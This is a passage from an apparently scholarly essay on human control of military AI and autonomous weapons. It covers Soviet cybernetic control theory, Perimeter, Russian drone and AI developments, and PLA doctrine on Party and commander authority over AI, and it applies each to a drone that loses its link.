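A drone could do the same only if it could recognise people and weigh their safety against the threat to the town. If it reasoned like the evacuation vehicle, it might decide that protecting the town was the larger purpose and attack. Hepworth and colleagues' framework would let the commander prevent this by making the protection of bystanders absolute, but only if somebody thought of it before launch. Devitt's method makes it more likely that somebody would, because people rehearsing the mission in simulation would probably meet a crowd beside a vehicle. They could then write a rule such as "if people are present and the link is down, do not fire".

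The US directive's more general rule requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, and otherwise to stop or request further input. This drone can't request input, so it should stop, provided it can recognize that the people make a difference.

The German manual forgave a wrong move more readily than inaction. That was reasonable when the officer concerned had years of training and would answer for the result. An armed machine that has no such training and cannot answer for the result should do the opposite and hold its fire when it is in doubt and out of contact. It may then spare a vehicle that turns out to be a launcher and fires on a town an hour later.

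## Control as a feedback loop in Soviet and Russian military theory

Soviet theorists described an army under command as a system in which commanders send orders down, subordinates send reports back, and each new order corrects for what the last report showed. The Russian word for this process is *upravlenie*. Soviet theory started from this exchange between headquarters and subordinates, whereas mission command prepares subordinates for the moment when contact with headquarters fails.

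*Fundamentals of Tactical Command and Control*, a book for officers by Ivanov, Savel'yev and Shemanskiy, defines control in general before turning to battle. It appeared in Moscow in 1977, and the US Air Force sponsored an English translation in 1984. The Russian title refers to the *upravlenie* of troops in combat. The translators usually render this word as "command and control" for troops and "control" for an autopilot, which makes a single Russian concept look like two in English.

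### One diagram for machines, organisms and armies

The Russian concept of control is partly American in origin. It came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948 after wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. The Soviet press denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but Soviet scientists and officers embraced it a few years later.

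A control system, as Ivanov and colleagues describe it, consists of a control organ that decides, an object of control that acts, and channels between them:

```
                  orders (command information)
  CONTROL ORGAN  ------------------------------>  OBJECT OF CONTROL
                 <------------------------------
                  reports (status information)
```

The control organ receives a report, compares it with the plan, decides what to change and sends a new order. It repeats this cycle until the controlled object has completed its task. Interference can disturb the channel that carries reports or the one that carries orders. Control sooner or later breaks down if the organ stops getting information, making decisions or passing on tasks.

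The same diagram fits a driver who turns the wheel at a bend, a body that regulates its blood sugar, and a battery commander who opens fire on a radar report. An army stacks many such loops. A platoon leader is the control organ for the squad leaders and an object of control for the company commander. Ivanov and colleagues still distinguished armies from machines. They called it a gross error to equate a living cell with a tank regiment, because people set goals consciously and work through social relations.

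The book also uses a related term, "direction", for the work of higher authorities that coordinate, educate and choose personnel. The Communist Party therefore "directs (not controls)" the building of communism, and the Ministry of Defence directs the armed forces. The difference is slight, since the book also lists "direction" as a synonym of control. But the distinction places the Party above the daily reports and corrections, where it decides what the loops are for and who runs them. The recent idea of a human "over" the loop is similar, though nothing suggests that one came from the other.

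In the book, someone who monitors troops also gathers information, compares it with the plan and issues corrections, so monitoring isn't really a separate function. The Russian word behind "monitoring" is almost certainly *kontrol*, the term that Russian UN texts use for "human control". If so, *kontrol* meant more in Soviet military theory than its everyday sense of inspection, because it included the power to correct.

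### Where the human stands in the loop

Ivanov and colleagues call a system automatic if it can operate without a person's direct participation, following a program that a person wrote. They call it automated if a person takes part. These terms are easy to misread in English, because a Russian "automated control system" consists of commanders and staff using computers, while an autonomous weapon would count as automatic.

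Under this definition, even an automatic system has a human author. This recognizes the human role, but it also lets a government claim human control over any machine, which was Article 36's complaint about the British promise of 2013. The definition fits modern software badly too, because engineers choose the data and training method for a neural network, but nobody writes the rules it uses to distinguish a truck from a tank.

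If a person is one element of the loop, a definition of "human control" has to specify which one. A person can be the control organ, a sensor, a relay or the object that carries out the order. A Russian targeting system called Glaz/Groza separates these roles. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a drone pilot places a crosshair on a target and clicks. The software extracts the coordinates and calculates the firing data, and an officer passes them to the gun crew. The pilot then marks where the first round landed, and the software calculates the correction. This has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. People take part at nearly every step, but a diagram of the loop doesn't show whether any of them has considered if the target is lawful.

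The people in the loop can also become objects of control. In 2025 the Russian military began collecting drone footage, telemetry and strike results, and linked each pilot's record to a personal number. Instructors can see whether a pilot is improving, and developers train AI models on the same data.

The feedback loop provides a demanding test of human control. Someone must act as the control organ, receive enough information in time to decide, and have a working channel to correct or stop the system. But this test does not cover the goal, since a unit can carry out an unlawful attack with excellent feedback.

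Soviet officers relied on an older principle, one-man command, for authority and responsibility. Staffs and computers may prepare a decision, but only the commander has the right to make it, and the commander answers personally for the result. In *Raising Troop Control to the Level of Modern Requirements*, Marshal of the Soviet Union Zakharov (1975) dismissed debates about the difference between control and command as scholastic. He held that controlling troops meant commanding and leading them, and that leading people came first. The article appears to date from the early 1960s, and the CIA circulated it in translation in 1975.

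That position works as long as the objects of control are people. Machines make it necessary to distinguish command from control, because an officer can have full authority over a weapon that no longer responds. Ivanov and colleagues partly anticipated this by classing a soldier's handling of a weapon as control of equipment, separate from control of troops.

### Controlling an enemy

Soviet theorists also applied the loop to opponents. Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, defines reflexive control as giving a partner or opponent specially prepared information so that they voluntarily make the decision one has chosen for them. For example, a commander who wants the enemy's reserves in the north might have engineers make noise at a northern river crossing and let a false order fall into enemy hands. The enemy general, perhaps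 reasoning soundly from this evidence, concludes that the attack will come in the north and moves the reserves there without anyone having ordered it.

Chotikul argues that the Soviets practised this long before they had a theory of it, and that cybernetics helped them to formalise it. Vladimir Lefebvre, a central figure in that work, later moved to the United States. The study is weaker on why the theory arose in Russia. Chotikul calls it exploratory, and it draws on interviews with only two émigrés and discusses an old theory that traced Russian character to the swaddling of infants. National character isn't needed to explain the use of deception, since the Allies also used dummy equipment and false radio traffic in 1944 to make German commanders expect the main landing at Calais.

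Ivanov and colleagues objected to using the word "control" for an enemy, because a commander cannot demand reports from the enemy or give its troops orders. They accepted that strikes, camouflage and disinformation can force an enemy to act where and when it suits one's own side, but they called this influence.

The objection is weaker when the opponent is a machine, although this is an inference and the book does not discuss it. A human general may notice that the evidence is too convenient, but a weapon that attacks anything with a certain heat pattern will attack a heated decoy, probably every time. Someone who knows the pattern and can watch the weapon respond can both steer it and observe the results, which is close to a complete feedback loop. Ivanov and colleagues did see the underlying risk, and wanted soldiers ready to take over from their instruments if the enemy had learned the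 program.

### Computers and the commander

By 1977 Soviet planners expected automated troop control systems to gather reports, update the map and perform calculations for the staff. Ivanov and colleagues credited much of this vision to foreign armies, especially the American one. They gave a simple model for air defence, in which the expected number of enemy aircraft shot down is a product:

M = N × n × p × r × s

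Here N is the number of anti-aircraft weapons, n the number of rounds each can fire during one attack, p the probability that a round brings down an aircraft, r the reliability of the fire control system, and s the share of the weapons that take part. With ten weapons, two rounds each, a 40% chance per round, 90% reliability and 80% participation, the formula gives 5.76 aircraft shot down. A commander could use it to compare deployments within minutes, although it overstates the result if two rounds hit the same aircraft.

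Ivanov and colleagues did not think a whole battle could be reduced to such a formula. A commander wants to save time, troops and ammunition at once, and these goals conflict. Morale and the abilities of the opposing commanders are hard to measure, and much of the data is incomplete or false. An enemy would also eventually learn any "victory equation". They cited the eighteenth-century general Suvorov, who attacked a Turkish army of 100,000 with 10,000 men, relying on a judgment about the quality of both sides that no calculation would have supported. They thought that computers made the commander's creativity more important and that the human had to keep the decisive role.

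Zakharov drew a more centralising conclusion from the speed of nuclear war. He argued that commanders had to give up long reflection and conferences with subordinates, and that the top had to control more than it had in the Second World War. Later official theory left subordinates some room. *Soviet Troop Control and the Power Distribution* (Snyder, 1987) quotes a Soviet military dictionary that lists centralisation as a principle but lets subordinates show initiative in how they carry out a mission, much as NATO thinking did.

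### Perimeter

The Soviet nuclear system Perimeter is a hard case for human control because people exercise almost all of their authority over it in advance. Moscow has never published a full description, so public knowledge depends heavily on former officers. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on one of them, Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on nuclear command links. According to Hoffman, Perimeter entered service in 1985. The leadership could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the leadership failed, a small duty crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would, in flight, radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version without a crew and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty.

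As Hoffman describes it, Perimeter is automated rather than automatic in Soviet terms, because the crew takes part. The crew is a control organ if its members may weigh the evidence and refuse, but it is closer to a relay if they must act whenever the conditions hold. In that second case, the last real decision was the leadership's decision to activate the system. Outsiders can't tell which description is right, and it may depend on who is on duty.

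Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint, arguing that leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful radar warning. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the sensors and links will not fail together in the kind of crisis that would lead someone to switch the system on. The United States also delegated authority in advance. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and until 1991 the United States kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders, though these lacked Perimeter's sensors.

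Defense One (2021) reported on a paper suggesting that Russia might try to bring AI into nuclear command and control. That could be a large change. Perimeter's conditions, as Hoffman reports them, are few and fixed, so the leaders who activate it can know what they are authorising.

### Russian writing on military AI

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022. CSIS finds that Russian doctrine uses AI to interpret sensor data and to forecast outcomes, such as the pace of an advance and the likely losses, so that commanders can compare plans. The commander still makes the decision. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, likewise found that the ministry's guiding approach kept a human in the loop.

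*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) surveys Russian military publications from 2014 to 2024. Russian scholars still treat automated command systems as cybernetic systems, but they distinguish older systems, which follow predefined rules, from AI that learns and adapts. Some claim that AI can make wartime decisions with incomplete information. Others expect fully autonomous combat robots, perhaps after 10 to 15 years of development. Since the early 2020s, several have also raised ethical risks. Puranen and Kukkola caution that these debates do not fully match what the armed forces plan and buy.

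Recent Russian announcements mostly concern AI that advises commanders. In June 2026 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, promised AI-assisted decisions in air defence by November, according to Teslova's *Russian defense minister says Moscow developing AI system* (2026). In July a deputy defence minister said that command bodies were using a reference system based on a large language model in their daily work, TASS reported in *Russia’s top brass discusses how Army embraces AI, trains drone specialists* (2026).

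Russian accounts disagree about whether an operator's moral judgement prevents harm or contributes to it. The military analyst Alexei Leonkov, in Sputnik's *Russian Military’s AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO’s Experiments* (2026), says that some air defence missiles already engage targets automatically, but that no Russian military AI is fully autonomous. He argues that a person must stay in the loop to consider the risk to civilians, because AI cannot turn moral norms into numbers. The Russian Federation's 2025 submission to the UN on military AI comes close to the opposite view, listing the operator's mistakes, physical state and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm that AI weapons could reduce. Both are public statements by a state or its media, so neither is good evidence of what officers believe.

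Battlefield evidence does not fit the official line well. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous attack drone, the V2U, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found computers able to run recognition software but no components that would let an operator control the drone. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate in groups by visual markings. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in this finding, but the missing radio parts are fairly concrete evidence.

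If the finding is right, the V2U drone does not meet the Soviet definition of control, because after launch no reports reach a commander and no corrections reach the drone. Ivanov and colleagues would have seen it only as an automatic machine running its program.

### Theory, practice and how Russian any of this is

Soviet theory is a poor guide to what Soviet and Russian headquarters did. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a historical study, says Soviet thinkers understood the new military technologies of the 1970s and 1980s better than their Western counterparts did but never put their ideas into effect. Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* says decision-making was still done largely on paper when reforms began in 2008, three decades after the manual had promised automated systems. The reforms cut the stages an order passed through from 16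 to 5.

Later projects also struggled. A unified tactical control system went into production by 2018, but CSIS reports unreliable data links, poor integration between units and weak resistance to jamming. In Ukraine, Russian troops instead used a hiking app for maps and the gaming platform Discord for live drone video. When the authorities banned Discord in 2024, many units kept using it through private networks. Glaz/Groza seems to have begun outside the ministry, which then adopted it and taught it in military schools. Soldiers built much of the feedback loop they use themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the army waits for the centre to design everything.

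Centralised habits also exist outside Russia. Russia plans to connect every sensor, commander and weapon, which CSIS compares with the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and American commanders in Vietnam had earlier been inclined to supervise from above. The Soviet tradition probably matters most for vocabulary and training. It gave officers one set of terms for people and machines, which makes it easy to put a machine in a person's role.

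For example, Russia has a standing demand that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" be able to shut a weapon down. In a diagram of nested loops the two are interchangeable, because either can serve as the control organ for the level below, but the difference matters to anyone who wants a person to make the decision. The phrase would allow an automated system to control the shutdown, but it doesn't show that Russia intends this, since the 2025 submission says elsewhere that human beings are always responsible for decisions to use force.

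### When the link to the drone fails

In the test case of the drone that finds people beside its target, the radio link is lost, so the commander can neither receive reports nor send orders. On the Soviet definition, the commander no longer controls the drone, even if he or she set its limits carefully before launch.

A smaller loop still runs on board the drone. The camera supplies information, the program selects an action and the motors respond. This loop can correct only for what the software detects, which may not include the bystanders. Ivanov and colleagues expected a soldier to take over whenever the situation no longer fitted the program, but nobody can do so here. A relay aircraft might restore the channel. A higher-level machine might also call off the attack, but only if it had information about the people and could reach the drone.

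Reflexive control adds another problem, because the enemy may have broken the link on purpose. An enemy who knows that the drone attacks when it loses contact can jam it near a decoy vehicle parked among civilians. If the drone instead holds its fire near people, the enemy can keep civilians beside the rocket launchers, which the law of war forbids but some forces do. Whichever rule the designers choose, the enemy can use a jammer to decide when it applies. Commanders should therefore assume that the enemy knows the rule when they choose it. Holding fire at least keeps the enemy from turning the drone on civilians.

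## Party authority and the human commander in Chinese military thought

In China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), a commander and a political officer run each larger unit together. Soviet advisers helped build the PLA, but Soviet officers held that one commander decides and answers for the result. The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the state, and its first rule of command is that the Party leads it absolutely. Discussions of "human control" in China can therefore easily confuse whether the Party controls its officers with whether those officers control their machines.

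### How the Party commands the army

The political officer, or commissar, is formally the commander's equal, but Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, finds that the commissar tends to dominate because he controls promotions and awards and keeps the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. Both belong to the unit's Party committee, which makes the important decisions by consensus, even in combat.

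In an emergency, a commander may take a tactical decision alone but must justify it to the committee afterwards, according to one of the studies by American officers summarised in CASI's *PLA Organization and Command Culture*. A brigade commander under air attack, for example, could move the troops at once and explain later why the move could not wait. Another study in the collection argues that commanders hesitate because they fear the Party's reproach.

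The Central Military Commission is at the top and normally has seven members. Under the "chairman responsibility system", its chairman, Xi Jinping, has the final say over its work. Authority at the top is therefore personal, unlike the collective authority in the units, and it has become more so since Xi began removing the other members. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. According to Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, this left the commission with only Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Brookings' *Is China’s military as strong as it looks* interprets the purges as aimed less at corruption than at absolute political control.

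The Party also doubts its officers' competence. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes the "five incapables", a criticism Chinese leaders began making in 2015. It says that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA responded by making exercises more realistic and calling on front-line officers to show "subjective initiative", a Marxist term for people's capacity to shape events by their own efforts.

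It is unclear how much initiative PLA officers have in practice. One of the studies that CASI summarises describes a PLA leader who lost communications in an exercise, departed from the script to reach his objective, and was reprimanded. Another reports that commanders of surface-to-air missile batteries may now engage targets without a divisional commander's order. These accounts may both be accurate, since air defence leaves no time to ask for permission. Neither is strong evidence, though, because both papers are by foreign officers studying a secretive army.

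### Controlling officers and controlling machines

The Party controls officers through promotions, personal files, study groups and sessions in which they confess their mistakes. These methods don't work on machines such as drones, so the Party can control them only through the people who specify, buy, authorise and operate them.

The Party can have control over an officer without anyone having control over his weapon, as when a loyal officer launches a drone that he cannot recall. A disloyal officer may also have full control of a drone and use it against the Party. Diplomats who demand meaningful human control worry about the first case, while a ruling party has at least as much reason to worry about the second. This distinction is an inference, and Chinese military writers seldom draw it in public.

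Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, argues that the PLA is trying to reconcile incompatible goals, because it wants the benefits of autonomy while the Party demands absolute control of its army. In PLA teaching, ethics is a political subject, and good conduct follows from the Party's guidance. But anyone who uses an autonomous weapon hands control to software at some point, which Metcalf considers unacceptable under current PLA doctrine.

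Yet none of the Chinese texts on AI ethics that Metcalf examined discussed the Party's role. They covered accountability, civilian deaths and the law of war, much as Western texts do. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps a wider range of official, military and academic sources and identifies "the primacy of Party-led human control" as one of three defining principles. The two findings are compatible if military writers take Party control for granted and so don't mention it. That is plausible in an army where nobody may question Party control, but it is hard to test, because a text that never mentions the Party would then count as evidence of the Party's importance.

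### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation (CSET, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*). Roughly, the first brings engines and armour, the second brings networks and precision weapons, and the third brings AI. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, finds that the 2020 edition of a strategy textbook from China's National Defence University made intelligentised warfare the dominant model of future war.

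Writers disagree about what "intelligentized warfare" is. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, quotes officers who define it as warfare supported primarily by AI technologies and methods. Some writers see it as a revolution, and others as an advanced stage of informatisation. CNA (2021), an American research organisation, surveyed 52 articles and found that most of the writers did not define the term explicitly, though they described a combination of human and machine intelligence.

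The main idea about command is that computers will move from assisting decisions to sharing in them. Today's systems collect and pass on reports, but some PLA authors expect them to become a "command brain" that works out decisions with the commander. Li Minghai of the National Defence University goes further and thinks neural networks could eventually make strategic decisions without people. Iida finds that most writers still want humans to have the final say at the higher levels, but they have not reached a consensus or even settled on a term for joint decisions by people and machines.

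On 31 December 2024, an article in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, described the preferred division of labour as "humans plan and AI executes". According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report, the article left final decisions to human commanders because AI cannot reflect on its own actions or take responsibility for them.

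The formula is less restrictive than it sounds, because "executing" a plan can include choosing targets. An earlier PLA Daily article, by Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Science, proposed how much discretion a machine should have. The table is based on Iida's account of the article.

| Level | Typical decisions | Role of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | choosing targets, permitting attacks | central, with command authority in air, missile and network defence | direct command in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in complex surroundings |
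| Campaign | planning operations, assigning tasks, allocating resources | takes over part of the authority | keep the rest |
| Strategic | personnel, when to start and stop fighting, weapons that can kill on a large scale | auxiliary | final decision |

Yuan and colleagues justify the top row on the grounds that a person may react too slowly to stop an incoming missile. Their scheme keeps human authority strongest where the political stakes are highest and weakest over individual attacks, where Article 36 wanted a human decision. A government could follow the scheme, claim human control over war and still use autonomous weapons.

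Human control is least controversial at the strategic level. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. It exercises supreme command in computer war games but is confined to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

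One part of this thinking rests openly on tradition. In 1938 Mao Zedong wrote that weapons are important in war but that people are decisive, and Xi has repeated the point. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) describes a PLA Daily article that applies this principle to unmanned systems and bases it on the army's Marxist ideology. The officer who wrote the article concludes that the armed forces must attend to their people's morale, skill and political education, but Mao's principle does not establish whether a person must approve each shot.

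### On the loop and the right to fire

PLA writers also distinguish between having a human in, on and out of the loop. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter, 2022) summarises an article whose author calls having a human in the loop an intermediate stage and expects technology to push armies towards having a human on the loop. The author presents this change as the normal course of development, whereas Western critics of autonomous weapons often describe it as a loss of control.

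In another article in the same issue, a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy writes that human supervisors must be able to monitor unmanned systems and intervene, and that they should evaluate each mission afterwards so that they can adjust the next one. CNA reports that the researcher wants the PLA to give experienced operators reasons to stay and to train them in several steps, including courses on AI. The researcher treats oversight as a skilled job, which official statements about human control rarely do.

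Kania concludes that PLA thinking has been more pragmatic than American and NATO debate. PLA thinkers look for arrangements that help to win and do not treat traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement. Their approach differs less from American policy than from American debate, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person in the loop either.

Some Chinese officers do want a firmer rule. Metcalf describes a 2021 exchange in PLA Daily between two writers, Liang and Hong. Liang expected unmanned systems to take over nearly all combat, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must keep the "right to fire", because fighting from a distance lowers the threshold for war and weakens moral restraint. Hong cited the number of civilians killed by American drones as evidence and based the moral argument on the law of war, with nothing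 specifically Chinese or Marxist in it.

In a 2020 article, Wu and Qiao warned that when an intelligent weapon goes wrong, blame spreads across designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors and becomes hard to assign to anyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had described much the same problem two years earlier, although nothing in Metcalf's account suggests that Wu and Qiao took the idea from them.

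These articles are difficult to interpret. A PLA researcher who is worried about accountability may summarise Western scholars' worries instead of recommending a policy, because recommendations are the Party's prerogative. Metcalf found only a handful of texts with some authority, and concludes from them that the PLA will probably not field fully autonomous systems in the near term but would adopt them once it was satisfied that it could control them. China's diplomacy is also hard to interpret. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the human role. At the UN, China has defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly.

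### What Lim counted

A larger body of evidence shows how consistently the PLA publicly affirms the human commander's authority. Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim then identified themes by searching for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

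| | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentisation or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |

The second row is a modest finding. The affirming articles grew from just under 5% of AI coverage to about 6%, while the number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the increase in affirming articles mostly matched the growth in coverage. It is still significant that enthusiasm for AI did not displace the message. The reasoning was also stable: machines process information and offer options, but only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

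Lim also found that arguments about the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. The topic probably explains part of that ratio, since any article about military AI is likely to mention battlefields. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends commanders against algorithms may also be defending them against political interference.

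Nothing appears in PLA Daily, an official newspaper, without approval, so its articles cannot show what officers privately believe. Lim therefore treats them as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to saying. The articles also cannot show how a particular missile behaves when it loses contact, or what the classified rules are. Keyword matches can mislead too, since an article that merely reports another army's policy could contain the same phrases. The study does show that the PLA has repeatedly told its own members that commanders decide, which would make an open reversal awkward.

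### Can machines make up for distrusted officers?

In *China's AI Arsenal*, a Foreign Affairs article, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) argue that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command. The leaders may therefore turn to AI decision systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps, in a military that last fought a war in 1979. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports from the article that relying too heavily on such systems could cause escalation.

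Their evidence comes from thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026) examines these documents in more detail. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy but weaker evidence of why, because the United States also buys decision-support software and few people take this as a sign that it distrusts its officers.

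Lim replies that PLA Daily gives the idea of replacing commanders almost no support. If the leadership is pursuing it, it is going against the institution's stated position. But the two sides may be addressing different questions. Lim's articles concern authority, meaning who makes the final decision and answers for it, while Bresnick and colleagues are concerned with competence. An inexperienced commander can keep full authority and still approve whatever the software recommends, because he has no basis for disagreeing. The software would then in effect determine the decision, even though everything PLA Daily says about the commander making the final decision would be true.

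Lim also objects that the software would learn from dishonest reports. Lim argues that purges make officers afraid to report bad news, so they exaggerate their units' readiness or fake the results of exercises. Decision systems that use readiness, logistics and personnel data would then take in those errors. The commander would receive the same false picture as before, but it would seem more objective because it came from a computer. Target recognition and undersea tracking are less exposed to this problem because they learn mainly from sensors.

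The leadership knows about part of this problem. Disciplinary regulations that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". PLA Daily has published about 340 articles connecting AI with data quality or management, and the annual count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. A separate set of articles deals with false reporting. Lim searched for a link between the two subjects using several phrasings and found no article that said frightened officers could corrupt the data that military AI depends on.

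That silence may mean that PLA experts haven't seen the connection, or only that they can't publish it. Lim considers even the second possibility serious, because an army cannot openly correct a problem it cannot name. This probably overstates the importance of the newspaper, since engineers can discuss bad data in classified meetings. How much false reporting harms the software also depends on which data it uses, and the public evidence does not settle that. A well-designed system might even expose some lies, for example by comparing a unit's reported readiness with its fuel use, but its designers would need permission to trust the fuel records over a general's report.

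### A Chinese proposal for mission command

Another response to weak commanders is to train them to decide for themselves. In 2022 four PLA officers published an article on mission command in *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission. According to Wortzel, they traced the idea through American manuals from 1905 onwards and argued that it draws on the spirit and initiative of subordinates. They implied that the PLA should study and perhaps adopt it.

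The officers quoted Friedrich Engels and Mao on the human element in war and borrowed Xi's words about initiative. They also argued that mission command reflects Marxist dialectics, because subordinates examine the conflicting sides of their own initiative. Wortzel interprets these references as protection against the charge of admiring a Western method, though the officers may also have believed what they wrote.

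The proposal was not entirely isolated, since a 2021 PLA Daily article described mission command in much the same terms as NATO armies do. But its publication shows only that officers are allowed to discuss the idea. A 2015 manual on joint ground operations urged commanders to be flexible but did not mention mission command or the commander's intent. More recently, Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* reports a hope expressed in PLA Daily that realistic training will help personnel understand a commander's intent promptly. Such understanding is also useful under detailed command, so this doesn't show that the PLA is changing its method.

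Wortzel doubts that the PLA can adopt mission command while commissars supervise commanders and the Party punishes deviation. But Prussia developed mission command under a monarchy, so the method does not require a liberal state. Mao also recommended centralised strategy and decentralised command in battle for guerrilla forces led by the Party. Mission command does require that subordinates can make honest mistakes without losing their careers. The recent purges have made it harder to believe that PLA officers can do so, whatever the doctrine says.

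Wortzel expects Xi to prefer automation, with central orders and software leaving subordinates little to interpret. If the PLA also adopted Yuan and colleagues' scheme, it could let a machine select and attack targets within seconds while reprimanding a human officer for departing from a script. A ruling party might accept that because a machine has no political ambitions, although the machine would still carry out the orders of anyone who got hold of its controls.

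### Qian Xuesen and human–machine judgment

A possible source for PLA writers' recommendation to combine human and machine intelligence is Qian Xuesen (1911–2009), the engineer who led China's early missile programme. Qian trained and worked in the United States, where he published *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954. He returned to China the next year, after the American authorities accused him of communist sympathies and held him for five years.

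In the late 1980s Qian and his colleagues turned to what they called open complex giant systems, such as an economy, in which people are among the parts and no single set of equations describes the whole. Their method, "metasynthesis", moves from qualitative judgment to quantitative results. Suppose a government wants to know whether it can safely cut food subsidies. Economists, farm officials and others first state what they expect to happen and why. Analysts turn these opinions into a model, add data and run it. The experts then reject any results they find implausible and suggest changes. The cycle repeats until they agree on a conclusion that the results support. Qian proposed a "hall for workshop" that would bring the experts, data and computers together.

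People direct the process throughout and use the computer to test their ideas. These people work as a group, whereas Western discussions of control usually focus on one operator or commander. The group resembles a Party committee working towards consensus, but this comparison is an inference. Groups of experts also worked towards agreement in the Delphi method, which the American RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s.

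This does not amount to a separate Chinese tradition of control. Qian started from the same cybernetics as the Soviet theorists, who also wanted computers to calculate and commanders to judge. In 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider similarly proposed that people set the goals and computers do the routine work. Urbanomic's *Between the Human and the Machinic*, a chapter on Qian and AI, warns against assuming either that there is a distinctively Chinese AI or that Qian is important to its history. It also warns that recent attempts to present him as a prophet of current technology can detach his ideas from their context, the management of society and the state.

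Present-day PLA language resembles Qian's. Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, expected a human–machine composite to become the highest form of intelligence. Kania reports this without tracing it to Qian, and American officers also discuss human–machine teams. Qian's method is best understood as a Chinese school of systems engineering. It could help a staff plan a campaign over several weeks, but it offers little to someone supervising a weapon that acts in seconds.

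### The drone that loses its link

The drone in the test case has lost its radio link and found bystanders beside its target. Choosing and attacking one vehicle is a tactical decision, so Yuan and colleagues would normally be willing to leave it to the machine. But they want direct human command when the surroundings are complex or the case is politically sensitive, and the unexpected bystanders could meet both conditions.

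Nobody can take direct command when the link is down, so the exception works only if someone applied it before launch, by forbidding unsupervised attacks in that area or by programming the drone to hold fire when it detects people. A Party committee might well insist on such limits near a town, because killing a family there could change the politics of a war. It would have less reason to insist on them in a remote valley, although the law of war gives a family there the same protection.

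The answer is simpler under Hong's "right to fire". People must control the decision to fire, so a drone that cannot contact them may not attack. The formula "humans plan and AI executes" does not settle the question, because the humans made a plan but did not mention bystanders in it.

A human officer in the drone's position could act at once and justify the decision to the Party committee later. The drone can at most supply a recording, so the committee would have to question the commander who launched it. The commander might answer that the drone had passed its trials. If a frightened unit had faked those trials, the commander would have launched the weapon without knowing that it could not recognise people, and the officers who did know would have had strong reasons to keep quiet.

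## Roles, remonstrance and standards in classical Chinese philosophy

Chinese thinkers worried about officials who kept quiet out of fear more than two thousand years before the People's Liberation Army existed. In the Warring States period (453–221 BCE), kingdoms fought for survival, and their rulers took advice from thinkers who disagreed about how one person can direct thousands of others. Confucians wanted the ruler to lead by example and his officials to object when he went wrong. Legalists expected little from anyone's character and relied on standards, rewards and punishments. Daoists advised rulers to interfere as little as possible.

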